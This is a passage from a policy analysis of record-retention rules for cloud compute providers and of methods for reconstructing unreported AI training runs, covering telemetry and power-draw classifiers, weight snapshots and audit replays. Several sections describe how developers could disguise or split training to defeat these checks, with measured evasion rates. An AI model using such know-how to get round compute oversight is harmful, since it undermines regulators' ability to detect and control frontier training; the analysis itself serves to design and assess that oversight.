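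Under direction (iv), all service providers, companies and government organisations must keep logs of all their computer systems for "a rolling period of 180 days" and store them in India. They may delete each day's logs after 180 days. If a training run ends on 30 June, the provider may delete the last of the run's logs in late December. For several years after that, it will still have records of who the customer was and when it rented the machines, but it may have no record of what the machines did.

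CERT-In justifies both duties by saying that the information it needs to analyse and investigate incidents is sometimes missing or not readily available. It does not explain in the directions why customer data must be kept ten times as long as logs. One plausible justification is that names take up far less space than logs, but names are also more personal. The directions do not require deletion when either period ends.

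A third duty, in direction (vi), requires cryptocurrency businesses to keep records of their customers' identities and financial transactions for five years. They must be able to reconstruct each transaction, including the parties, their IP addresses, the time and the amount. An investigator of a training run would want the same kind of link between identity and activity. However, the direction does not define when the five years start, so a business cannot tell whether to count from the transaction or from the end of the customer relationship.

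Breaking the directions could initially lead to up to one year in prison or a fine of 100,000 rupees, according to SFLC.in, an Indian digital rights group. The Internet Freedom Foundation's *CERT-In guidelines on cybersecurity* criticises both periods as contrary to the principle of storage limitation. Singh (2022), writing for the Internet Society, called the logging requirement overbroad because it applies to every organisation and system. On 27 June 2022, the day the directions were due to take effect, CERT-In's *Extension of timelines for enforcement of Cyber Security Directions* (2022) gave small businesses more time to comply and providers more time to set up validation of customer details.

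VPN companies reacted more strongly, because many promise customers that they keep no records. The law firm Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan's *Analyzing the new CERT-In directions* noted that NordVPN, Proton VPN and Windscribe were reportedly considering moving their servers out of India. ExpressVPN, Surfshark and NordVPN removed their Indian servers in June 2022, and Proton VPN did the same in September.

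The withdrawals show that a retention duty in one country can drive services elsewhere. They are weaker evidence about compute providers, which already keep names and bills and cannot easily move a data centre full of AI chips. Their customers can move more easily, because they can avoid a five-year record by renting chips in another country, as the American commenters also warned.

### Banking, export-control and sanctions records

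The American proposal closely resembles the identification rule for US banks, but the banking rule starts the retention period at different times for two kinds of record. Under 31 CFR 1020.220, a bank must keep a customer's identifying information for five years after the account closes, and its records of how it verified the customer for five years after making them. The Commerce Department took over nearly the same list of records but proposed a single retention period for all of them.

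The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, also requires countries to make financial institutions keep records for at least five years, so that they can answer requests from the authorities. The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027, requires them to keep records for five years after the business relationship ends. Unlike the American banking rule, it then requires them to delete personal data unless another law justifies keeping it. An authority can extend the period by up to five years in an individual case if it needs the data to investigate money laundering or terrorist financing.

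Section 762.6 of the US Export Administration Regulations requires companies to keep records of covered transactions for five years from the latest of several events, including the export, any known re-export and the end of the transaction. If an agency has requested a record, the company may not destroy it without that agency's written permission, even after the five years. The November 2026 rule on remote access to AI chips is part of the same regulations, so data centre operators probably have to keep records of transactions under it for five years too.

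Sanctions records must be kept for longer. In April 2024 Congress extended the limitation period, the time the government has to bring a case, from five to ten years for violations of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The Treasury Department then changed section 501.601 of its sanctions regulations to match. Since 12 March 2025, anyone who carries out a transaction subject to US sanctions rules has had to keep a full record of it for at least ten years.

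Linking the two periods makes sense because a company's own records are often the main evidence of what it did. But the limitation period only sets how long a case is legally possible. It does not show how often investigators need a nine-year-old record, or whether they need all of it.

The change also affects the cloud proposal, which relies on the same Act for its penalties. Congress extended the limitation period five days before the Commerce Department's deadline for comments. If the Department adopted its draft unchanged, it could penalise a provider up to ten years after a faulty identity check, even though the provider might have been allowed to destroy the record of that check much earlier. A cautious provider would probably keep the record for the full ten years to defend itself, so the two-year minimum might not be the usual retention period in practice.

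### AI laws

The EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, sets separate retention periods for documentation and logs. Under Article 18, the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, must keep its technical documentation available to the authorities until ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and professional users to keep the system's automatic logs for a period suited to its purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. This makes sense because documentation describes a product that may stay in use for many years, while logs grow daily and can contain personal information.

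Developers of general-purpose models must record in their technical documentation the computational resources they used for training, for example the number of FLOP. If the developer is outside the EU, its representative there must keep a copy of this documentation until ten years after the model goes on the market. An investigator could compare the recorded figure with a compute provider's billing records, if the provider still has them. But the ten-year period starts only when the model goes on the market, so it may never start for a model that the company uses only internally.

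The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois regulate AI developers, so they do not determine how long a compute provider must keep its customer records. California's SB 53 sets one narrow retention period, requiring developers that remove sensitive passages from a safety document before publishing it to keep the unredacted information for five years. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further and would have required developers to keep unredacted safety protocols and test results for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. The governor signed the act on condition that amendments would bring it closer to the Californian law, so the original text may not match the duties that start in January 2027.

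### Why the starting event matters

Suppose a customer opens a compute account on 1 March 2024, finishes a large training run on 30 June 2025, and keeps using the account until closing it on 31 March 2031. The table applies each rule's formula to this account, although some of the rules, such as the banking rules, do not cover compute providers.

| Rule | Record | Period and starting event | Earliest deletion date in the example | Duty to delete afterwards? |
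|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cloud proposal | Identity and verification | At least 2 years after closing or last access | March 2033 | No |
| CERT-In directions | Customer data | 5 years or longer after registration ends | March 2036 | No |
| CERT-In directions | System logs from the run | Rolling 180 days | December 2025 | No |
| US banking rule | Identifying information | 5 years after the account closes | March 2036 | No |
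| US banking rule | Verification notes from 2024 | 5 years after the bank makes them | March 2029 | No |
| EU anti-money-laundering regulation | Customer checks and transactions | 5 years after the relationship ends | March 2036 | Yes, for personal data |
| US export controls | Record of the rental for the run | 5 years after the latest listed event, here the end of the rental | June 2030 | No |
| US sanctions | Record of the rental for the run | At least 10 years after the transaction | June 2035 | No |

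Under the two-year rule, the provider must keep the customer's identity until 2033, nearly eight years after the run. The five-year export rule allows it to delete the record of the run in 2030, before the account closes. If the two years instead ran from the day the provider first recorded the customer's name, it could delete the name in March 2026, eight months after the run.

For names and addresses, it is better to start the retention period when the account closes, since the provider needs to know who its customer is while the account is open. That starting point works badly for login records. The American proposal would make a provider keep relevant 2024 login times until 2033, and if a customer stayed for 20 years, the provider would have to keep the oldest ones for 22 years. This would be hard to defend in the EU, because the Court of Justice objected in 2014 to a retention period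 that did not distinguish between categories of data. The period for login records could instead run from each login, similar to the banking rule for verification notes.

The retention period for billing records can start at the end of each rental. The customer's name is then kept at least as long as the billing record it belongs to, provided the retention period for names is no shorter than the one for billing records. The same is true in the regulations under the British Act of 2014.

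### Minimum duties and maximum limits

Most of the rules above set a minimum period but no fixed maximum. This is true of the American cloud proposal, the CERT-In directions, the US banking, export-control and sanctions rules, and the AI Act's log duty. The EU anti-money-laundering regulation sets both, since institutions must keep personal data for five years and normally may not keep it longer.

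Other laws can set a maximum retention period. In the EU, the GDPR's storage limitation rule still applies after a minimum period has ended. The United States has no general federal privacy law, but CCIA counted 16 states with comprehensive consumer privacy laws in April 2024 and noted that such laws often restrict the storage of personal information. California's, for instance, forbids businesses to keep personal information longer than reasonably necessary for the purpose they disclosed. These limits are flexible, and few of them cover records of a company's chip-hours.

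### What providers keep by default

Where no law requires providers to keep records, their own settings determine which records are kept. The three largest cloud companies document fixed retention periods for the logs that customers can consult. These logs record administrative actions, such as who started or stopped a machine and when.

Amazon's CloudTrail shows the last 90 days of such actions by default, and Microsoft's Azure activity log also covers 90 days. Google Cloud keeps its administrative audit logs for 400 days, and customers cannot shorten this period. Customers of all three can copy the logs to their own storage to keep them longer, but someone who wants to hide a training run has no reason to do so.

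Amazon's CloudWatch service stores measurements of running machines in less detail as they age, keeping one-minute data for 15 days, five-minute averages for 63 days and hourly averages for 455 days. Hourly network traffic averages for the training run that ended on 30 June 2025 would have remained available until late September 2026. They might still show that machines exchanged data steadily for weeks, but they would no longer show brief interruptions.

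The companies promise to delete workload content. Microsoft keeps a customer's stored data for 90 days after a subscription ends, so the customer can retrieve it, and deletes it within another 90 days. Google commits to deleting customer data within 180 days of the customer's instruction.

Providers publish exact retention periods for the logs they delete within months, but not for the identity and billing records that an investigator would need years later. Amazon states in its privacy notice for cloud services that it keeps personal information for as long as its purposes require, or as the law requires, for example for tax and accounting. Heim and colleagues found the same open-ended practice in 2024.

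## What investigators need to reconstruct a past training run

Suppose someone uses an AI model in a serious cyberattack, and an agency suspects that the model came from a training run nobody reported. The agency has to establish whether there was a large run, how much computation it took, who was behind it and whether they reported it. By then the compute provider may have deleted some of the best evidence. The table lists the best record for establishing each of these facts, and what investigators can use if that record is gone.

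| Question | Best record | Best substitute | What the substitute leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a large run? | Daily usage records, with telemetry that identifies training | The contract or invoices for the hardware | Whether the customer trained a model or did something else |
| How large was it? | Chip-hours for each type of chip, with measured utilisation | A cumulative total of chip-hours, with an assumed utilisation | The exact number of FLOP, and how many runs they went into |
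| Who ran it? | Identity records linked to the account | Bank records of the payments, login addresses | Who controlled the company that paid |
| Was it reported? | The agency's file of reports | The developer's copy of its report | Whether the agency received it, unless there is a receipt |

### Estimating the size of a run

The simplest sign of a large run is the hardware. Heim and colleagues point out that a customer who rents tens of thousands of AI chips joined by a fast network is much more likely to be training a large model. The network matters because chips can work on the same run only if they can exchange data. The same number of chips spread across unconnected clusters would be much weaker evidence, so it helps if the provider records which cluster a customer used.

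Investigators can then estimate the computation with a simple formula:

Total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × time in seconds

Utilisation is the average share of their peak speed that the chips achieve. It is well below 100% in large runs because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another.

A training run on 20,000 Nvidia H100s at 40% utilisation reaches 10^26 FLOP in about 146 days, by which point the customer has used about 70 million chip-hours. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second for the 16-bit arithmetic typically used in training. At 40% utilisation, the 20,000 chips together perform about 7.9 × 10^18 FLOP per second, or 6.8 × 10^23 per day.

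Billing records supply everything in the formula except utilisation. If an investigator assumes 100% utilisation, the upper limit for the same rental is 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. At 34%, the figure Heim and colleagues assume in one of their examples, the estimate falls to 8.5 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. In a close case, billing records can therefore show only that a customer could have crossed the threshold. A single additional figure, the measured average utilisation for the whole rental, would narrow the range considerably.

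The number format also affects the estimate. An Nvidia A100 can perform 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers but 624 trillion on 8-bit integers, according to figures cited in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026). The 2023 US executive order counted both integer and floating-point operations, so an investigator who assumes the wrong format could be off by a factor of two.

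### What 90 days of usage records show

Suppose the provider deletes each day's usage record after 90 days and keeps nothing else about the customer's usage. If an inquiry opens on the last day of the run, the remaining records cover 90 of the 146 days and account for about 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If it opens 60 days later, they cover only the final 30 days of the run and account for about 2 × 10^25. Both figures are below the 10^26 FLOP that the run reached. An investigator who did not know when the rental began might wrongly clear the developer.

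A running total would prevent this. Before deleting a daily record, the provider adds its chip-hours to the customer's total for that type of chip. The total would still be 70 million H100-hours whether the inquiry opened on the last day or two years later, which gives 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation. Unlike the daily records, the total doesn't show when the customer's staff work. Egan and Heim consider this kind of calculation easy for providers because they already bill in chip-hours.

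Neither a bill nor the total chip-hours shows whether a customer did one big run or many small ones. A customer who rents 2,000 H100s continuously for four years also accumulates about 70 million chip-hours, perhaps on hundreds of unrelated jobs. The provider can reduce this ambiguity by also recording the most chips the customer used at once and the rental's start and end dates. Heim and colleagues also want providers to estimate the rate of computation as well as the total. A high rate can reveal that a customer is doing part of a large run, even if the total at that provider stays below the threshold.

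### Who ran it and whether they reported it

If the compute provider has deleted the identity records that link the account to a company and its owners, investigators can turn to the bank that handled the payments, which usually has to keep customer records for at least five years. But those records may identify only a reseller, or a company that someone set up to make the payments. The IP addresses used to log in may lead investigators to an office if the internet provider still has records of who was using them.

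Providers have to keep identity records longer when a developer spreads a run over several accounts or providers. Suppose a developer rents 20,000 H100s from each of three providers in turn, for 49 days each, and moves the partly trained model from one to the next. Each provider supplies about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and only the sum crosses the threshold. To add the totals together, investigators must show that the accounts belong to the same developer, for instance because they share an owner, a bank account or a login address. They need all three sets of identity records at the same time to do this. If the first provider deletes its set 90 days after its rental ends, it does so on day 139, eight days before the run is over.

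Records from different providers also have to be comparable. If one keeps only a company name and another only a card number, investigators have nothing to match. Data transfers can provide another link, since providers meter the data entering and leaving a cluster and sometimes bill for it. Heim and colleagues suggest that the volume and timing of these transfers can help show whether machines elsewhere took part in a run.

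Whether the developer should have reported the run depends on the law at the time. An undated cumulative total would not show whether a run crossed the American threshold in December 2024, when the executive order was still in force, or in March 2025, after it was revoked. The provider should therefore also record the date a customer's total passed the threshold. The agency can then check its own files for a report, but if those files are incomplete, not finding one is only weak evidence that the developer never filed it.

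### Recognising training in telemetry

Telemetry helps investigators work out what a customer did with its chips, while billing records show only what it could have done. Heim and colleagues describe a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, which was 95% accurate at distinguishing AI workloads across ten model architectures. They doubt that such results would hold in a commercial data centre, because the researchers had mostly run the workloads themselves on a few kinds of hardware. Even a 5% error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

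Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested a classifier that separates training from all other work, the distinction that matters most to an investigator. They ran 162 workloads on nine types of Nvidia chip and recorded nine built-in measurements once a second, including power draw, temperature and memory use. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time and mistook about 3% of other work for training.

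They then disguised training in 20 ways, for example by mixing it with inference (running a finished model). The hardest disguises exploited knowledge of how an earlier classifier worked. The new classifier's accuracy on these was between 43 and 87% when it had not been trained on that type of disguise. Once it had been trained on examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time.

The machines in these tests had at most eight chips each, whereas a run on 20,000 H100s would need 2,500 eight-chip machines. Rahman and Tajdari argue that larger runs are harder to hide because the chips have to exchange so much data, and their classifier detected at least 99.6% of disguised training on several chips. This is encouraging, but the tests did not include a frontier cluster. The method also requires measurements that nobody has tampered with. Cloud customers normally do not control the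 system that collects them, but a customer who rents the bare machine and installs all the software might be able to falsify them.

Keeping all this telemetry would be impractical, because nine measurements a second from 20,000 chips over 146 days come to about 2.3 trillion readings. But the classifier was nearly as accurate with five seconds of data as with 30, so a provider could classify a workload while it is running, keep the result with a few short samples, and delete the rest. The samples would let an investigator check the result later with a better classifier.

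### Power measurements

Readings from a power meter outside the machines are harder for a customer to fake. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. They could distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy from five-second recordings. They tested only one chip, so the result may not carry over to other hardware. The probe also took ten million readings a second, which would be impractical to store for a whole run.

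*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method for detecting training from a whole facility's power draw. In a large training run, the chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, roughly once a second, so the facility's power draw rises and falls regularly. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

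The most effective disguise tested hid training in 73% of five-minute recordings, but over a full day the method still caught 87% of the disguised runs. In a small experiment, the disguise required 93% more compute to train the model equally well. However, other work can have a rhythm similar to training and set off a false alarm. The study also had no measurements from a real facility with many chips, so how well the method would work in practice is uncertain.

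The most important finding for retention is that the meter has to take at least two readings a second. At one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33%. The one-minute data that Amazon's monitoring service keeps for 15 days would be too coarse. A provider that averages old power readings to save space therefore destroys this evidence of training, even though the averages still show that the machines were busy.

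Power records are also a poor substitute for lost usage records. The energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the numbers involved and the chip's voltage, so two workloads can draw the same power while performing very different amounts of computation. In a paper on covert compute, Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much hidden work on A100 chips could not be ruled out even with a perfect power meter. In the worst case, it was 1.16 times the maximum the machine could have computed in its declared number format over the whole period. Under the strictest conditions they considered, which included letting inspectors rerun the declared work, it fell to 0.059 times that maximum. But rerunning the work requires the customer's code and data, which the provider normally does not keep.

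### Evidence held by the developer

The developer has the most detailed evidence, including its training logs, code, data and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). Investigators can use the logs to make a separate estimate of the compute. For a model that uses all its parameters (adjustable numbers) to process every token (piece of text), training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token. Training such a model with a trillion parameters on 16.7 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^26 FLOP.

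Investigators can compare this figure with the provider's chip-hours. If the chips could have done far more work than the logs show, the developer has to explain the difference. It may have used the time for experiments and failed attempts, or it may have trained a second model.

A dishonest developer can rewrite an ordinary log, so researchers have looked for ways to check one. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that AI chips save snapshots of the model weights in their memory at random moments. The chip would also compute a hash of each snapshot, a short fingerprint that changes if the snapshot changes, and the system would store the hash where the developer cannot alter it. The developer would keep a "training transcript" of its data, settings and checkpoints. An inspector who finds a hash would ask for the matching snapshot and the transcript of the training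 that produced it, and the inspector and developer would check the transcript together.

Inspectors would need to check only a sample of chips. Shavit calculated that for an owner of 100,000 H100s, checking 60 chips a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, if each chip saved a snapshot every ten days on average. The proposal needs special firmware, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that this kind of logging was one to five years away.

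A hash takes up almost no space, but it is little use without the snapshot and transcript, which the developer holds. Shavit would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit. This seems fair only if the developer had a duty to keep the material. Otherwise the developer could say that it routinely deletes old snapshots.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed tests for a transcript that take less compute. They found that a language model is unusually good at predicting text it has just been trained on, and that this effect fades as training continues. An inspector can test whether a checkpoint shows this effect on the data that the developer lists for the preceding stretch of training. If the developer made up the checkpoint, the effect will be missing.

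The protocol also derives the random seed, which determines the model's starting point and the order of the data, from the dataset itself. This makes it very hard to find a different dataset that would lead to the same model. With a 1% sample of the data, the new tests use 1.3% as much compute as the original training.

These memory tests cannot detect data that the developer left out of the transcript, because the inspector does not know what to test for. A developer could therefore omit data to make a run look smaller than it was. Rerunning a stretch of training can reveal the omitted data, but the inspector has to pick the right stretch and have suitable hardware. The protocol also does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, because nobody knows the data in advance. Choi and colleagues mainly tested it on GPT-2, a model with only 124 million parameters.

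### Rerunning parts of the training

Several papers from 2026 develop the idea of rerunning a sample of the training. In *OVIG* (2026), the trainer saves the training state at regular intervals and publishes a cryptographic commitment to these states when training ends. The commitment is a hash that ties the trainer to particular files without revealing them. Auditors pick some intervals, check the saved states against the commitment, and repeat the computation between those states. If the trainer has deleted the states, auditors cannot repeat the computation from the commitment alone.

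According to *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), the trainer has to save the weights, the internal values of the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights), the state of the random number generator, and the current positions in the data and the training schedule. With the weights alone, a rerun may give a different result even if the trainer was honest. The paper also notes that a valid hash shows that nobody has changed the record since the trainer committed to it, but does not show that the computation took place.

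An auditor who checks only a few training steps can easily miss a small deception. If k of a run's N steps would fail the check and the auditor picks s steps at random, the chance of finding at least one bad step is 1 − C(N−k, s)/C(N, s), where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n. For ten checks in a run of 200 steps, Xia and colleagues calculate a 5% chance if one step is bad and about 41% if ten are. They improve the odds in some cases by checking more of the steps with unusual measurements. So far they have tested the system only on fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model and takes much less computation than training one from scratch.

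Storing complete states for a large run takes a lot of space, and *SciCheck* (2026) offers a way to delete most of them early. After each epoch, or pass through the training data, the trainer commits to its checkpoints. A random draw then selects segments to check, and the trainer keeps those and deletes the rest. The randomness is generated only after the commitment, so the trainer cannot prepare for the draw.

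This would suit a short retention period, but it has drawbacks for investigations. Large language models are often trained on most of their data only once, so a single epoch can be the whole run, and the draws would have to be more frequent to save much space. Investigators also could not examine a week they later came to suspect if the draw had missed it.

Most of these methods require the developer to show an inspector its data, code and model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests rerunning parts of the training in a data centre that both sides trust. Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually make this disclosure unnecessary, since they let someone prove a statement about a computation without revealing the underlying data. But the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes proofs of training as prototypes, and training as substantially harder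 to prove than inference.

| Method | What someone must have stored | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Weight snapshots (Shavit) | Hashes from the chips, the matching snapshots and the training transcript | Needs special chip firmware |
| Memory tests (Choi and colleagues) | Training data and its order, code, random seeds and checkpoints | Cannot find undisclosed data; does not cover reinforcement learning |
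| Rerunning intervals (*OVIG*) | Training states at regular intervals and a commitment to them | Covers only the intervals that auditors choose |
| Rerunning selected steps (Xia and colleagues) | Complete training states, the data for each step and sealed records | Tested only on fine-tuning |
| Early random draw (*SciCheck*) | Commitments and the segments from the draw | Nobody can examine other segments later |
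| Zero-knowledge proofs | The proof and the commitments it refers to | Still at the prototype stage |

The developer, or whoever trained the model for it, has to create and keep all of this evidence except the hashes in Shavit's scheme. A developer that wants to hide a run is unlikely to commit to its checkpoints voluntarily, and the developer may no longer exist when the inquiry begins. In either case, the best remaining evidence is the compute provider's records of customer identity and chip-hours. Investigators can at least use these to identify who had enough computing power for the run.

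## How to weigh late investigations against the cost of keeping records

How long a compute provider should keep its identity and billing records depends partly on how late inquiries into training runs start. Nobody has measured this for compute, but police have requested old telecom records for decades, and some governments have tracked how old those records were.

### The age of requested telecom records

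Most requests concern recent data. In 2008, about 70% of the telecom data that authorities in nine member states requested was at most three months old, and about 90% was at most six months old, according to Mildebrath and González Vidal's summary of the European Commission's 2011 evaluation of the Data Retention Directive. The table gives the exact shares and compares them with figures for Estonia from Milieu's *Data Retention for law enforcement purposes* (2020), a study for the Commission.

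| Age of the data when requested | Nine states, 2008: all data | Nine states, 2008: internet data | Estonia, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 months | 67% | 56% | 43% |
| 3 to 6 months | 19% | 19% | 19% |
| 6 to 12 months | 12% | 18% | 38% |
| Over 12 months | 2% | 7% | – |

The Estonian column has no figure for data over a year old because companies there had to keep data for only 12 months. Deletion rules seem to have affected requests in other countries too. In Milieu's survey, investigators in countries with mandatory retention most often asked for data up to one year old, which was usually the legal maximum. In countries without mandatory retention, they most often asked for data three to six months old, and German investigators asked for data less than a week old.

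Germany probably differs because investigators request the data they expect to get, not because crimes come to light so much faster there. Several respondents from Austria, Germany and Slovenia told the researchers that they don't request data they believe the company has already deleted. Their unmet need is therefore missing from the statistics on both the age of requests and failed requests. Requests can also fall for legal reasons. In Ireland they fell by 12% a year from 2015, possibly because the police worried that courts would reject the evidence.

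This bias can be large. Suppose the records investigators want have an average age of 12 months, their ages follow the exponential curve described below, and companies delete everything after 12 months. About 62% of the requests companies can still answer would then concern data up to six months old, which matches the Estonian share for 2018. But only 39% of all the records investigators wanted would be that recent. The Estonian figures are therefore compatible with a much greater need for old data than they seem to show.

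The assumed curve is not an exact match. It gives about 17% of requests for data between nine and 12 months old, but in Estonia the share was 26%. Investigators may have hurried to request data before it was deleted, or asked for everything the company still had.

The delay also depends on how an offence is discovered. German investigators of theft and robbery told Milieu that short retention periods were not a fundamental problem, because victims usually notice such crimes within a day. Another respondent described a cyberattack that nobody detected for two years, until the attackers activated ransomware. An unreported training run is more like the cyberattack, since it has no immediate victim to complain.

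### Whether retention helps investigators

Requests for old records may be rare but important. For the Commission's 2011 evaluation, most governments said that data older than three or six months could be crucial, particularly for investigating organised crime, terrorism and complicated financial offences. Finland reported that retained data had been important or essential in 56% of 3,405 requests. Such figures presumably rest on investigators' judgement, and they do not show how many cases the police could have solved with data companies would have kept for billing anyway.

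Attempts to find better evidence have mostly failed. After Germany's Constitutional Court struck down the country's retention law in March 2010, the Max Planck Institute (MPI) for criminal law studied the consequences but could not yet quantify them reliably. Milieu asked investigators in ten countries how often telecom data had decided a case, but they had no precise statistics. Compiling them would have meant reviewing every investigation and trial individually. The survey also received only 34 complete replies from law enforcement.

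According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the European Commission asserted in a June 2025 policy paper that providers often delete data before they receive a request. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, wants the Commission to prove this with a detailed inventory of the affected cases. In its *Submission to the European Commission's Call for Evidence for an Impact Assessment* (2025), EFF points out that national experts advising the Commission also struggled to produce statistics. It also cites Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office as saying that storing IP addresses for seven days is enough to solve around three quarters of relevant cases.

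That last figure comes from a police paper on child sexual abuse, where online platforms report many suspected offences automatically. Other cases may take much longer to reach the police. The lack of statistics also doesn't show that retention is useless, since nobody has collected the data that would settle the question. But the lack is a problem for governments, which have to show that a retention duty is necessary. The European Court of Human Rights has been more lenient about evidence. In *Škoberne v Slovenia* (2024), it had no doubt that telecom data could be of considerable importance to law enforcement, although it acknowledged that "this point has not been demonstrated by any empirical data".

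Only one academic study has measured the effect of retention laws on crime rates across Europe. *Crime Prevention Effects of Data Retention Policies* (Maennig and Wilhelm, 2023) used data from 2000 to 2019 for 147 regions in 12 countries. Countries introduced retention in different years, so the study could compare regions where it had begun with regions where it had not. It controlled for income, unemployment, education, population density and age structure.

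The study found no significant change in total crime in the year a retention law took effect. Total crime was 4.9% lower than in the comparison regions after one year, 8.3% lower after two and 9.7% lower after three. Property crime was 8.2% lower after two years, but the estimate for the third year was not statistically significant. When countries abolished retention, total crime rose by about 4% and property crime by 8 to 10% within one to three years. The study found no reliable effect on violent crime.

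The 2026 version of the University of Hamburg's *The Impact of Data Retention on Crime* covers 11 countries and reports that property crime fell by 7 to 8% two years after a data retention law took effect. The share of crimes the police solved rose only slightly, so Maennig attributes most of the effect to deterrence. He also warns that the effect may fade as offenders change their methods.

These effects are large, but there are reasons for caution. The 9.7% estimate has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 17%, and falls to 5.9% if the model leaves out regional trends. The choice of statistical method also matters a great deal, because a more conventional one gives the opposite result, a small rise in crime. Maennig and Wilhelm have a good reason to reject that method, which can give misleading results when countries adopt a law at different times and its effect varies.

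The comparison group is also small. According to the dates in the working paper, only Austria, Belgium and Slovakia had yet to introduce retention in 2010, and by 2012 only Belgium was left. The paper's uncertainty calculation treats regions as the relevant units, although each law covered a whole country, so the results probably look more precise than they are.

Even if the estimates are right, they are little help in deciding how long compute providers should keep records. The study compares having a retention law with not having one, so it cannot show whether two years works better than six months. It also mostly concerns crimes such as theft and fraud. A developer might be more likely to report a large training run if it knew its provider kept records, but there is no comparable evidence for this.

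### How late compute inquiries start

No public dataset covers the time between a training run and an inquiry into it, or between illegal access to cloud computing and its discovery. The US rule on remote access to AI chips has been in force only since November 2026, so there has hardly been time for violations to occur and be discovered. The best available evidence is a handful of cases with known dates that involve other kinds of delay.

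| Case | Earlier event | Later event | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, an open language model | Training ended on 6 July 2022 | Release on 12 July 2022 | 6 days |
| OpenAI's GPT-4 | Training ended in August 2022 | Release on 14 March 2023 | About 7 months |
| Nvidia A100 chips sent to China through a Florida company | Shipments between October 2024 and January 2025 | Charges made public in November 2025 | 10 to 13 months |
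| Nvidia B300 servers sold to China from Taiwan | Sales after Nvidia announced the product in March 2025 | Charges in August 2026 | At most 17 months |
| Cadence chip-design software sold to a Chinese military university | First sale in February 2015 | US government demanded records in February 2021 | 6 years |

The time between training and release matters because the public cannot misuse a model before it is available. If OpenAI's compute provider had deleted its records six months after GPT-4 finished training, they would have been gone before the release. An inquiry also has to wait until someone causes harm with the model and investigators trace the model to its developer. If the developer has published the model's weights, people may keep using copies for years.

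The export cases show how long illegal sales can stay hidden. *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes American cases filed between November 2025 and October 2026. In each, a company bought the hardware legally in the United States, and intermediaries then diverted it to China. Because the original sale looked innocent, investigators had to follow the goods through several companies. The oldest of these cases involves the Florida shipments.

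Sellers can also mislead inspectors. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) reports allegations that three people at the server maker Super Micro Computer helped send at least $2.5 billion worth of servers to China and used fake equipment to deceive an American inspector. In the Taiwanese case in the table, which concerns 130 servers, prosecutors consider an Nvidia manager the central figure, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026).

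Prosecutors usually learn of an offence well before they file charges. In the Florida case, investigators stopped two later shipments, so they must have known about the scheme before November 2025. The delays until charges in the table therefore overstate how long a provider would have had to keep its records before an inquiry began.

The cases also have a bias in the opposite direction, because they include only breaches already discovered. The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, so no breach of those restrictions discovered so far can have stayed hidden for more than about four years. An average time to discovery based on these AI chip cases would therefore probably be too low. The Cadence case is older because it concerned sales to an organisation already on an export blacklist.

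### Coverage as a function of the retention period

The coverage F(R) of a retention period R is the share of inquiries that begin within R of the event. For a compute provider, the event might be the end of a rental. F(R) counts only breaches that eventually lead to an inquiry, so 90% coverage doesn't mean investigators will discover 90% of breaches.

The retention period must start from the same event as the delay. If it starts when each daily usage record is created instead, the earliest records may already have been deleted by the time of an inquiry that counts as covered.

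A simple assumption is that an inquiry that has not begun yet is equally likely to begin in any coming month. The delays then follow an exponential curve:

F(R) = 1 − e^(−R/m)

Here m is the mean delay and e is about 2.718. The 2008 telecom figures fit a mean of about 2.5 months, so keeping records for three months would cover 70% of requests, and six months would cover 91%. The curve fits older data less well. It predicts that less than 1% of requests will concern data over a year old, but the actual share was 2% overall and 7% for internet data.

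A mean of 2.5 months would be optimistic for compute, given how long the chip cases took. If the mean is 12 months, keeping records for six months covers 39% of inquiries, one year covers 63%, two years 86% and five years 99%. The 12-month mean is only an assumption, but it shows that copying a retention period from telecom law could be misleading, because six months would cover 91% of inquiries if the mean is 2.5 months but 39% if it is 12.

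Each additional year of retention also adds fewer inquiries than the one before. If the mean delay before an inquiry is 12 months, the second year adds 23 percentage points to coverage and the fifth adds about one. The cost of each additional year does not necessarily fall in the same way.

### What longer retention costs

The most obvious risk of keeping records is that someone may steal them. In September 2022 an attacker obtained the personal data of about 9.5 million current, former and prospective customers of the Australian telecom company Optus. The data included identity document numbers for about 2.1 million people, and roughly 900,000 of those people's documents had already expired. Optus could hardly have used an expired document to check a customer's identity again, but a criminal might still use its number with a name and birth date.

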